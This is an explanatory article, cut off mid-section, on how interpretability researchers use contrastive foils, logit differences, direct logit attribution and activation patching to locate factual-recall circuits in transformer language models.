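# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of how language models retrieve facts

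## What is a knowledge-retrieval circuit, and what does it mean to explain an answer by comparison?

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable model ranks "German" first. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must have stored it during training, or stored something that allows a good guess. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, call the task of retrieving a stored fact "factual recall". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, want to know which internal steps retrieve the fact. An answer can take the form of a knowledge-retrieval circuit, which is a limited set of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that supposedly retrieves the fact.

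Researchers look for such circuits mostly by comparing two prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They look for the internal differences that account for the different answers, "German" and "English". Each fact of this kind has a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The Merkel prompt, whose answer the researcher wants to explain, is the clean prompt, and the Gates prompt is the counterfactual prompt. "German" is the target, and "English" is the foil, the alternative answer that the model could have given but did not.

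### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take several. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still like because it is small enough to analyze in detail, has 12 layers.

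The vector that the model carries along at each token position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and never replace it outright. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at token *i* and layer *l* as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the vector in the residual stream, *a* is what the attention heads of that layer add, and *m* is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer adds. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on and brings over a mixture of the information there, mostly from the positions with the largest weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. An MLP layer works on each position separately, using only the vector at that position to compute what it adds.

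In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Merkel" can therefore include information from "The mother tongue of Angela" but not from "is". The model predicts its answer from the vector at the last position, "is". Attention heads must move whatever the model has retrieved about Merkel from the name to that position, because no other component moves information between positions.

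After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates these scores and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "German" is one point higher than the logit for "English", "German" is about 2.7 times as probable.

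A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each prompt, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Most experiments on factual recall change activations without changing the weights.

### Circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition of a circuit that much later work follows. It represents the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the computation, such as attention heads, and whose edges connect the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". To find what a circuit computes by itself, Wang and colleagues knock out every node outside it and take the logits the model then produces.

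Researchers developed much of the method for finding circuits by studying the indirect object task, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The task needs no stored fact about anyone, since both candidate names are in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small that contains 26 attention heads and only 1.1% of all head and token-position pairs.

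Definitions of a circuit differ in how strict they are and in what they count as a part. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) requires a circuit to be a *minimal* subgraph, one with no unnecessary parts, and attributes the formal concept to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Wang and colleagues took attention heads as their units and did not intervene on the MLP layers. Others use learned features, directions in the model's internal space that seem to stand for something a person can name. A Google DeepMind team that wanted to describe a "fact recall circuit" studied only facts about which sports athletes play, because it judged that it first needed a narrow task.

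### A stock of facts

Many of the facts in this literature come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test a method for editing facts inside a model. They took each record's subject, relation and true attribute from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and paraphrased prompts, and added a false attribute that another subject has under the same relation. The false answer is therefore the same kind of thing as the true one. For example, Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara, and the false answer in its record is Glasgow.

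One of the relations is a person's mother tongue. *CollabEdit* (2024), a paper on model editing, reprints record zero, which concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux and gives "French" as the true attribute and "English" as the false one. The record includes paraphrases of the main prompt and ten neighbour prompts about other native French speakers, among them Léon Blum and Montesquieu. The paraphrases test whether an edit carries over to other wordings, and the neighbour prompts test whether it wrongly changes answers about other people. The record also lists prompts about native English speakers such as Douglas Adams and Paul McCartney. It therefore already gives researchers who study recall without editing most of what they need for a comparison, namely a target, a foil, and other subjects for whom the foil would be correct.

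The dataset may contain facts that a given model has not learned. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the *false* attribute the higher probability in 22.2% of the records on which Meng and colleagues tested it. For GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the figure was 16.3%. A study of recall has to set such records aside first, because they contain no successful retrieval to trace. Both models are weak by present standards, but the precaution applies to any model.

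Other studies use prompts of the same form. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) gives the example "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) introduces PairedFacts, 145 pairs of factual prompts for experiments that swap one set of tokens for another.

### Three uses of "counterfactual"

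The word "counterfactual", which gives the CounterFact dataset its name, has three different meanings in this field, and one study can easily involve all of them.

"Counterfactual" can refer to a changed prompt. The researcher replaces "Angela Merkel" with "Bill Gates" and runs the model on the new prompt without altering its computation. The correct answer to the new prompt is "English".

"Counterfactual" can also refer to an internal state. The prompt is still about Merkel, but the researcher overwrites part of the model's computation, such as the output of one attention head. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the word for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. The new value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value that the same head had on the Gates prompt. Using the value from the Gates prompt is called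 activation patching, the field's main technique. Some writers use "counterfactual" only for changed prompts that flip the answer. Mueller thinks this is too narrow, because setting a neuron by hand also produces an effect that the model would not otherwise have shown.

The remaining use of "counterfactual" is for a false statement. Meng and colleagues wrote such statements into a model's weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) and *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) instead put them in the prompt, with lines such as "New Fact: The mother tongue of Daniel Pennacchioni is Russian" before a question about the same man. In the running example, the researcher would tell the model that Merkel's mother tongue is Russian and then ask what it is. The subject and the true answer stay the same, but the prompt now contradicts what the model has stored. If the model answers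 "Russian", it has followed the prompt. The experiment with Bill Gates is quite different, and the phrase "counterfactual prompt" properly refers to that one.

### Varying the cause

Changing prompts and overwriting activations are both based on an idea about causes that David Hume stated in 1748 and the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. In the version Mueller quotes, an event E causally depends on an event C if and only if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

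Let C be the output that some attention head produces on the Merkel prompt, and E the answer "German". Both occur in the ordinary run, so we only need to test the other half of the definition, that E would not have occurred without C. An interpretability researcher can do this by overwriting the head's output, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and looking at the answer. A historian who wonders whether a war would have broken out without an assassination can only imagine the alternative. Mueller points out that a neural network is a *complete* causal graph, with nothing outside it that helps to turn the input into the output, and few other sciences study such an object.

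The definition still needs some adjustment because an event can fail to happen, but a head always outputs some vector, so it is not obvious what "had C not occurred" should mean. One option is to set the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the head's usual output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and other names. This average removes whatever varies across the sentences, such as which name the head outputs, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name at all. For Merkel, the equivalent would be an average over prompts about many people's mother tongues, which would remove the person and keep the information that the prompt asks for a language. The choice of replacement therefore determines which counterfactual is tested, and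 researchers who say they "removed" the same head may have removed different information.

Effects also vary in size. Overwriting a head may lower the logit for "German" but still leave it the highest, so researchers report the size of the change (the indirect effect) rather than the yes or no of Lewis's definition. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, which matters when a model has a second way to reach the same answer.

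### Fixing the alternative

Suppose the experiment shows that the model's answer, "German", depends on many things, including the name in the prompt, the words "mother tongue", the first layer, and the last layer. All of these are causes of the answer, but we still need to decide which of them explains it.

From the 1970s onwards, a group of philosophers argued that a "why" question is incomplete unless it states the alternative. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells Germund Hesslow's example of a barn that burned down. Oxygen and dry hay caused the fire as much as the dropped cigarette did, but they were also present in the barns that did not burn. In 1990, Peter Lipton turned this idea into a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart among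 the events that led to Q not happening. For "Why German rather than English?", the prompt's mention of Merkel is the cause of "German", and the missing counterpart is a mention of a native English speaker. The words "mother tongue" are not part of the explanation because they would be in the prompt either way.

Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the ordinary question demands far more than the person asking wants, because it requires a full account of why P happened and another of why Q did not. There is some evidence that people explain by contrast without prompting. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021), ten people answered 100 commonsense questions and explained their choices however they liked. They explicitly contrasted the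 right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the cases from one test and 64% from the other. Both tests offer exactly two options, though, which makes it easy to explain by contrast.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanations to language models and distinguished them from counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation shows why, on a given input, the model predicts the target instead of the foil. A counterfactual explanation shows how to change the input so that the model becomes more likely to predict the foil. A contrastive explanation can change with the foil even when the prompt and answer stay the same. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" favours "barking" over the foil "crying", while "stop" favours it over "walking".

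A researcher who asks a counterfactual question varies the cause, while one who asks a contrastive question holds an alternative outcome, called the foil, fixed. Each method can be used without the other. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's tokens with random noise, restored single activations, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They varied a cause but used no foil. Some of Yin and Neubig's scores use a foil but leave the prompt unchanged, measuring how sensitive the gap between target and foil is to each word in the prompt.

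Most circuit studies compare two inputs and two answers at once. In the typical procedure Mueller describes, the inputs are "The manager" and "The managers", the completions are "is" and "are", and the score is often the difference between the two answers. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses two prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb form it calls for, and the experimenters copy the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. The Merkel and Gates prompts have the same design.

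Miller distinguishes a *foil*, an outcome that might have happened in the situation at hand, from a *surrogate*, an outcome that did happen in another situation. "English" is a foil on the Merkel prompt, so nobody can inspect the computation that would have led to it, but it is the model's actual answer on the Gates prompt, where every activation behind it is available. Researchers can therefore study a real computation in place of a hypothetical one. This answers the question about the foil only to the extent that the way the model reaches "English" for Gates resembles how it would have done so for Merkel.

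### From an effect to responsibility

A researcher overwrites a component with its value from the Gates prompt, sees the model's preference for "German" over "English" shrink, and concludes that the component is responsible for the answer. The general inference is that if changing a part changes the answer, that part is responsible for the answer. Wang and colleagues use the word "responsible" in their definition of a circuit. Meng and colleagues similarly hypothesized, from the effects of restoring activations, that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject. They then tested the hypothesis by editing weights.

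The premise of this inference is about an intervention that used a specific replacement value, pair of prompts and scoring method. The conclusion is about what the model does on the Merkel prompt without any intervention, so one can accept the premise and still doubt the conclusion.

A component that detects that the prompt asks for a language would do the same thing for Merkel and for Gates, so swapping its output between the two runs would change nothing. The comparison would miss this component even if the model could not answer without it. A component that responds to German-looking surnames would produce different outputs for the two prompts, and swapping them might well move the answer towards "English". This component would pass the test, yet it holds no fact about Angela Merkel and would push the answer towards "German" just as readily for an American with the same surname.

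## What does it measure to ask why the model gave this answer rather than that one?

To say that an intervention moved the model from "German" towards "English", researchers first need to measure how much more likely the model was to answer "German" before the intervention. Most use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the target ("German") minus its raw score for the foil ("English").

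This number has a simple relation to probability. Write $\ell_G$ and $\ell_E$ for the logits of "German" and "English", and $Z$ for the sum of the exponentiated logits of every token in the vocabulary. Both probabilities have $Z$ as their divisor, so it cancels from their ratio:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{German})}{p(\text{English})} = \log \frac{e^{\ell_G}/Z}{e^{\ell_E}/Z} = \ell_G - \ell_E$$

The logit difference between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is zero when the model assigns them equal probability. The logits of other tokens don't affect it. If an intervention lowers both answers' logits by ten, the difference doesn't change, even though the model may well answer with a third word. A researcher who reports only the logit difference should also check that the target is still the model's top answer.

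Very small logit differences mean little. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards any case with a difference below 1, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can alone shift the difference by about 0.5.

### Splitting the difference among components

The logit difference is popular mainly because it can be split into contributions from individual model components. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the final vector at the last position and that token's weight vector, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers added to the residual stream, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each attention head and MLP layer therefore has its own term in the logit difference. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. A positive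 term means that the component's output raises the logit of "German" relative to that of "English".

One step complicates this. Just before computing the logits, the model normalises the final vector, typically by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for models that divide by the root mean square of the vector's entries, $\rho$:

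$$\ell_G - \ell_E = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial vector, $a_i$ is the output of attention head $i$, and $m_l$ is the output of MLP layer $l$. The vector $w$ is the weight vector for "German" minus the one for "English", adjusted for a fixed rescaling that the model learned in training. In the two models studied, Qwen and SmolLM3, the sum matched the model's logit difference with a mean error below 0.05. The task there was to label items by following examples in the prompt. The contributions were spread widely, and it took 46 heads in Qwen and 45 in SmolLM3 to account for 80% of the direct effect.

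The formula is exact because it uses the $\rho$ of the actual run. But $\rho$ depends on every component, so removing one head would also change the contributions of all the others. A component's share of the score can therefore differ from how much the score would change without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared these two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text. They took each head's share of the correct token's logit, then measured how much that logit changed when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true change, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed scale in place of the normalisation, the error fell to zero, but the exact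 answers are about a slightly different model. They looked at single logits, so the error for a logit difference could be larger or smaller.

A component's total can also hide opposing contributions. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits each layer's term into learned features. In one example, the final layer contributed only +0.7 to a logit difference of 4.31. Features related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5 in that layer, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, cancelled most of that.

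For factual recall, the more serious limit is that direct logit attribution finds only the components that write the answer directly, and the fact may have been retrieved earlier. Suppose an MLP layer retrieves Merkel's language at the position of her name, and a later attention head carries it to "is". The MLP layer added nothing to the vector at "is", so its term is zero and the method attributes the answer entirely to the head.

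### How the foil changes the result

The following example is invented. Suppose that only two components affect the answer to the Merkel prompt, and that they add these amounts to three logits:

| | German | English | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Component B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Component A raises the scores of language names, as if it responded to "mother tongue". Component B raises the scores of words connected with Germany, as if it responded to "Merkel". With "English" as the foil, A contributes 3 − 3 = 0 and B contributes 2 − 0 = 2, so B accounts for the whole difference. With "Berlin" as the foil, and the same prompt, model and answer, A contributes 3 − 0 = 3 and B contributes 2 − 2 = 0.

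Both results are correct, since B separates "German" from "English" and A separates "German" from "Berlin". It would be a mistake to report that B, or A, "produces the answer" without naming the foil. If we deleted A, the logit difference between "German" and "English" would stay at 2, but "German" would tie with "Berlin" and the model would no longer reliably name a language.

The same thing happens in real models. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with classifiers, which choose among a few fixed labels. They took the weight vector of the chosen label minus that of the foil,

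$$u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

and projected the classifier's final internal vector $h$ onto the direction of $u$:

$$C(h) = \frac{u u^{T}}{u^{T} u}\, h$$

The projection keeps the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ and discards the part at right angles to it. A direction at right angles to $u$ has the same dot product with both weight vectors, so it changes both labels' logits equally and cannot affect the choice between them. Jacovi and colleagues scored an intervention by how far it lowered the chosen label's share of the two labels' combined probability. This share depends only on the logit difference, so it is the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1.

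One classifier that Jacovi and colleagues studied decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it, or did neither (the "neutral" label). Such models tend to choose "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. When the researchers removed the information about this overlap from the classifier's internal vector, the share of "follows" against "neutral" fell by 0.433, but its share against "contradicts" fell by only 0.006. Word overlap therefore affected the choice between "follows" and "neutral" far more than the choice between "follows" and "contradicts".

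The projection is now mostly of historical interest, but researchers constantly use the direction $u$, because it is the $w$ of direct logit attribution without the normalisation. For example, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses the difference between two answers' weight vectors to find components that respond to negation, and MLP layers tend to score high.

### Crediting the words of the prompt

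Another way to divide up a logit difference is by the words in the prompt. Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods for this. Let $q(y_t|x)$ and $q(y_f|x)$ be the model's outputs for the target and the foil on prompt $x$, and let $x_i$ be the vector for the prompt's $i$-th token. All three methods start from the gap between the outputs,

$$D(x) = q(y_t|x) - q(y_f|x)$$

and score each token as follows:

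$$S_{\text{norm}}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} D(x) \rVert_1 \qquad S_{\text{input}}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} D(x) \cdot x_i \qquad S_{\text{erase}}(x_i) = D(x) - D(x_{\neg i})$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} D(x)$ measures how fast the gap changes as the token's vector changes slightly. The first score adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which shows that a token matters but not which answer it favours. The second multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, so its sign shows which answer the token favours. The third sets the token's vector to zero ($x_{\neg i}$), runs the model again and measures the actual change in the gap, which requires an extra run for every token. Removing the foil's output from $D$ gives the ordinary versions of these scores.

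Yin and Neubig first tested the scores on grammar, where we have a good idea which word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, and checked how high each method ranked the relevant word in 12 sets of such sentence pairs. The contrastive scores mostly did better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the relevant word and the answer.

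Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, for a total of 4,000 guesses. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. The ordinary version of gradient times input raised this to 64.0%, and the contrastive version raised it to 65.6%. For erasure, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better, but a gain of about 1.5 percentage points is small. The task also suits contrastive explanations, since the students had to choose between the same two words that the explanation compared.

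Later work suggests that the contrast matters less when there are few possible answers. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that explained a medical occupation, either on its own or as opposed to another. When given a foil, people marked four words on average instead of eight, but otherwise chose similar words. Contrastive and ordinary explanations of the models' decisions matched people's markings about equally well. With two labels the foil is already implied, and with five it adds little. "Why this one?" is a much vaguer question for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

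In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) connected the scores for words with direct logit attribution. Their method, ALTI-Logit, first computes how much the vector at each position adds to the logit difference through attention in each layer. These vectors already mix information from several words, so the method then estimates each word's share of the mixture. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and a word makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the word's score is 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

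On grammar tests and the indirect object task, ALTI-Logit ranked the expected word higher than Yin and Neubig's methods did. But the expected word is only a human judgment about what the model *should* use. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the grammar sets because the model could infer that a verb must be plural from a word such as "many" just as well as from the noun. On those sets, a method that correctly pointed to "many" would have received a lower score.

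Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by testing their explanations on the model. They studied mistakes by small Qwen3 models on current benchmarks, with the wrong token as the target and a correct one as the foil. They traced the logit difference back with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. In 60 cases they masked the highest-scoring prompt tokens one by one until the model dropped its wrong answer. This took 1.7 tokens on average, against 3.7 when they ranked the tokens by a plain gradient method. Yin and Neubig's contrastive question is still in use, but the gradient scores they answered it with have held up less well.

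### Steps that both answers share

In the indirect object task, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and that the name is "Mary". Chughtai and colleagues object that the usual experiment measures only the second step. Its score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and its prompts all follow the same template, so anything that promotes names in general raises both logits and cancels out. They argue that factual recall has a similar first step, since the model uses the relation as well as the subject to retrieve the attribute. Component A in the invented example corresponds to this first step, and its contribution cancels out when the foil is "English".

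The natural reply is that this cancellation is the purpose of the method, as it is of Lipton's Difference Condition. Someone who asks "Why German rather than English?" already assumes that the answer is a language. Chughtai and colleagues concede that isolating one step is a valid research question, and ask only that researchers state which part of the behaviour they leave unexplained. I see no real conflict between the two positions. A problem arises when researchers contrast "German" with "English" and call the circuit they find "the circuit for recalling a person's mother tongue", because that circuit may lack the part that reads "mother tongue".

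Changing the relation while keeping the subject fixed can recover the missing part. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) does this with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". It converts the internal vector at a chosen position into scores for every token and subtracts one prompt's scores from the other's. At the final "is", the difference brings up capital cities on one side and "yen" and "dollar" on the other. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" as the next word for both prompts, so this prediction cancels, leaving vocabulary about places on one side and about money on the other. For Merkel, we could pair the original prompt with one that asks where she was born. The components that respond to her name would then largely cancel, and those that respond to the relation would stand out.

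### Choosing a foil

The choice of foil should therefore depend on the question. To study how the model uses the subject, we need another answer to the same relation, such as "English", and to study how it uses the relation, we need something else that is true of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues use whole sets of both kinds. For the capital of Germany, the first set includes "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", and the second includes "German", "Rhine" and "BMW". A component that raises "Berlin" along with the first set has a different function from one that raises it along with the second.

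The exact choice of foil may not matter much among foils of the same kind. Yin and Neubig compared frequent target words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils by the prompt words that explained the contrast. For the target "black", one group was mostly other colours and another was mostly nationalities and places. Tan and colleagues tried three more foils in each of 12 cases and found that, on average, 7.5 of the ten most important prompt tokens stayed the same. They tested only 12 cases, and the foils were all plausible at the same point in the text, so their result doesn't cover a change as large as that from "English" to "Berlin".

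Sometimes no good foil exists. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the foil lead the model back to a correct answer. They found no such token for about two thirds of the failures on tests of instruction following and multi-step use of software tools, and for over a third of those on mathematics and coding. Such foils are much easier to find for simple facts.

When a person asks only "Why did the model say German?", the researcher has to guess the foil. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people make this guess. They open with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and supposedly answered, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

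Besch and Gerstenberg showed 200 people 15 short scenes, including one in which the question is why Sally opened a window in a hot room. One group chose the alternative, or foil, that the questioner had in mind, for example that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning. Three other groups saw the same scenes and judged what would happen next, which alternative was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead, made with knowledge of the outcome, best predicted the choice of foil (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.58 for expectations beforehand and 0.62 for similarity). People seem to pick the alternative that looks most likely once they know what happened.

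Four language models did the same task less well. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend stating the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question. Their scenes concern everyday actions with three options each, so we can learn little from them about which foil a person would have in mind when asking about a fact. But if people have to infer the foil even when the question is about an open window, a paper on factual recall should state which foil it uses.

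### Answers of several tokens

Everything so far assumes that the target and the foil are single tokens. Suppose a prompt asks where an organisation has its headquarters, the target is "New York" and the foil is "New Delhi". If the tokenizer splits both names after "New", their first tokens are identical and the logit difference is zero, whatever probability the model assigns to "New York". With "London" as the foil, the difference is no longer zero, but a component can now raise it by promoting "New" for any reason, including as the start of "New Orleans".

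We can fix the first case by adding "New" to the prompt and comparing "York" with "Delhi". In general, though, we need the probability of the whole string. The model gives it as a product of probabilities, one for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log P(y|x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$Z$ still cancels at the first token where the two strings differ, because the text before it is the same. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, each with its own $Z$. The logarithm of the ratio between the strings' probabilities then includes these terms as well as the logits, and they do not split into a simple sum over components. Longer strings are also at a disadvantage, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Averaging the log probability per token removes some of this disadvantage,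 but the result is no longer the logarithm of a ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

Recent methods score longer strings despite these drawbacks. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes a score for a whole response from the model's next-token probabilities. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a chosen stretch of a stored response twice, once with the original prompt and once with some of the prompt's tokens masked, and divides the change among those tokens. Both runs use the same preceding response tokens, so the comparison concerns the same words throughout. Neither score includes a foil, so to contrast "New York" with "London", a researcher would have to score both strings and subtract one score from the other. Tan and colleagues, whose contrasts are all between single tokens, leave comparisons of whole phrases to future work.

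## How does swapping activations between two prompts locate a computation?

The logit difference measures how strongly a model prefers "German" to "English", but doesn't show which internal step produced the preference. Researchers look for that step with activation patching, which changes one internal state and then runs the rest of the model's computation from there. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) credits Vig and colleagues with introducing the method in 2020.

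### Three runs

The basic experiment takes three runs of the model. The numbers here are invented.

1. The researcher runs the model on the Merkel prompt and saves its activations. The logit difference between "German" and "English" is +4.
2. The researcher runs it on the Gates prompt. The difference is −3, so the model prefers "English".
3. The researcher runs the Gates prompt again and overwrites one activation, say the output of an early MLP layer at the last token of the name, with the value saved from the Merkel run. Earlier layers are unaffected, and every later layer works with the new value. The difference is now +1.9.

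The researcher then repeats the third run for other layers, positions and components, and plots the results. The two prompts need to line up token by token, because each activation has to go into the corresponding position of the other run. If "Angela Merkel" takes more tokens than "Bill Gates", it is easier to pick another person than to align the names.

Changing the name in the prompt moves the score from −3 to +4, a total effect of 7. Changing only the one activation moves it from −3 to +1.9, an indirect effect of 4.9. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. As *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, activation patching sets such a variable to the value it would have had under another input. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide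 the indirect effect by the total effect:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{counterfactual}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{1.9 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{4.9}{7} = 0.7$$

Here *D* is the logit difference in each run. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means the patch fully restored it.

### What a score of 0.7 means

In the ordinary Gates run, "English" is about 20 times as probable as "German". After the patch, "German" is almost 7 times as probable as "English", even though the prompt still names Bill Gates. This is good evidence that the activation carries information distinguishing Merkel from Gates, and that later layers can use it.

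The component may not store 70% of the fact, or any of it, because it may only pass on what an earlier component retrieved. Its clean activation already reflects the clean output of every earlier layer, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the extreme case, patching the vector at the last position after the last layer always gives a score of exactly 1, because the logits depend only on that vector, but this doesn't show where the model retrieved the answer.

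The score can also rise because "English" became less likely, without any gain for "German". If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both words the same logit, the difference is 0 and the score is (0 + 3) / 7, or about 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1. If an MLP layer retrieves Merkel's language at her name and an attention head carries it to "is", patching either one might give a score of 0.7. The scores then add up to 1.4 because both measure the effect of the same information, at different points on its way to the answer. If the model needs two components together, patching either one alone might give a score of 0, while patching both gives 1. Some components have negative scores because they push the model away from the right answer.

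Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together can have a larger effect on factual recall than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. In GPT-2 XL, they restored groups of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers at the last token of the subject. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sums, respectively. They suggest that patching a group stops corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers together do something that none of them can do alone. Either way, a high score for a group is not evidence that any single layer in it matters much.

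### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The example uses denoising, which copies a clean activation into the counterfactual run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies an activation from the counterfactual (Gates) run into the clean (Merkel) run to test whether the model needs the clean activation to keep its answer. Despite their names, neither has to involve random noise.

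Suppose noising the same MLP output lowers the logit difference on the Merkel prompt from +4 to +2.6, a loss of 1.4 out of 7, or 0.2. The activation is then nearly enough to bring "German" back in the Gates run, but replacing it in the Merkel run still leaves "German" ahead. The two results are compatible because other components in the Merkel run still carry information about Merkel.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

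| | The answer needs both A and B | The answer needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | No change | Answer restored |
| Noise A alone | Answer lost | No change |

Denoising misses components that work only together, and noising misses components that can replace each other, such as backup attention heads. When a patch leaves the output unchanged, *PatchLens* therefore infers too quickly that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. If the answer depends on both components A and B, denoising A alone changes nothing, even though A carries information the model needs.

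Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, because corrupting any of them prevents the circuit from producing "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already includes the effects of the head and both words. A set of activations that restores the answer is therefore a cross-section of the circuit, and the rest of the circuit may lie upstream.

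A swapped activation may be enough to change the model's answer only given everything the two prompts share, such as the request for a mother tongue, so the choice of prompts matters. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing the landmark ("The Louvre is in") or the language (an Italian version of the sentence), depending on what the researcher wants to trace. They advise starting with small changes, which narrow down what each component tracks, and using a wider range of prompts to test a finished hypothesis.

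### Random noise or another subject

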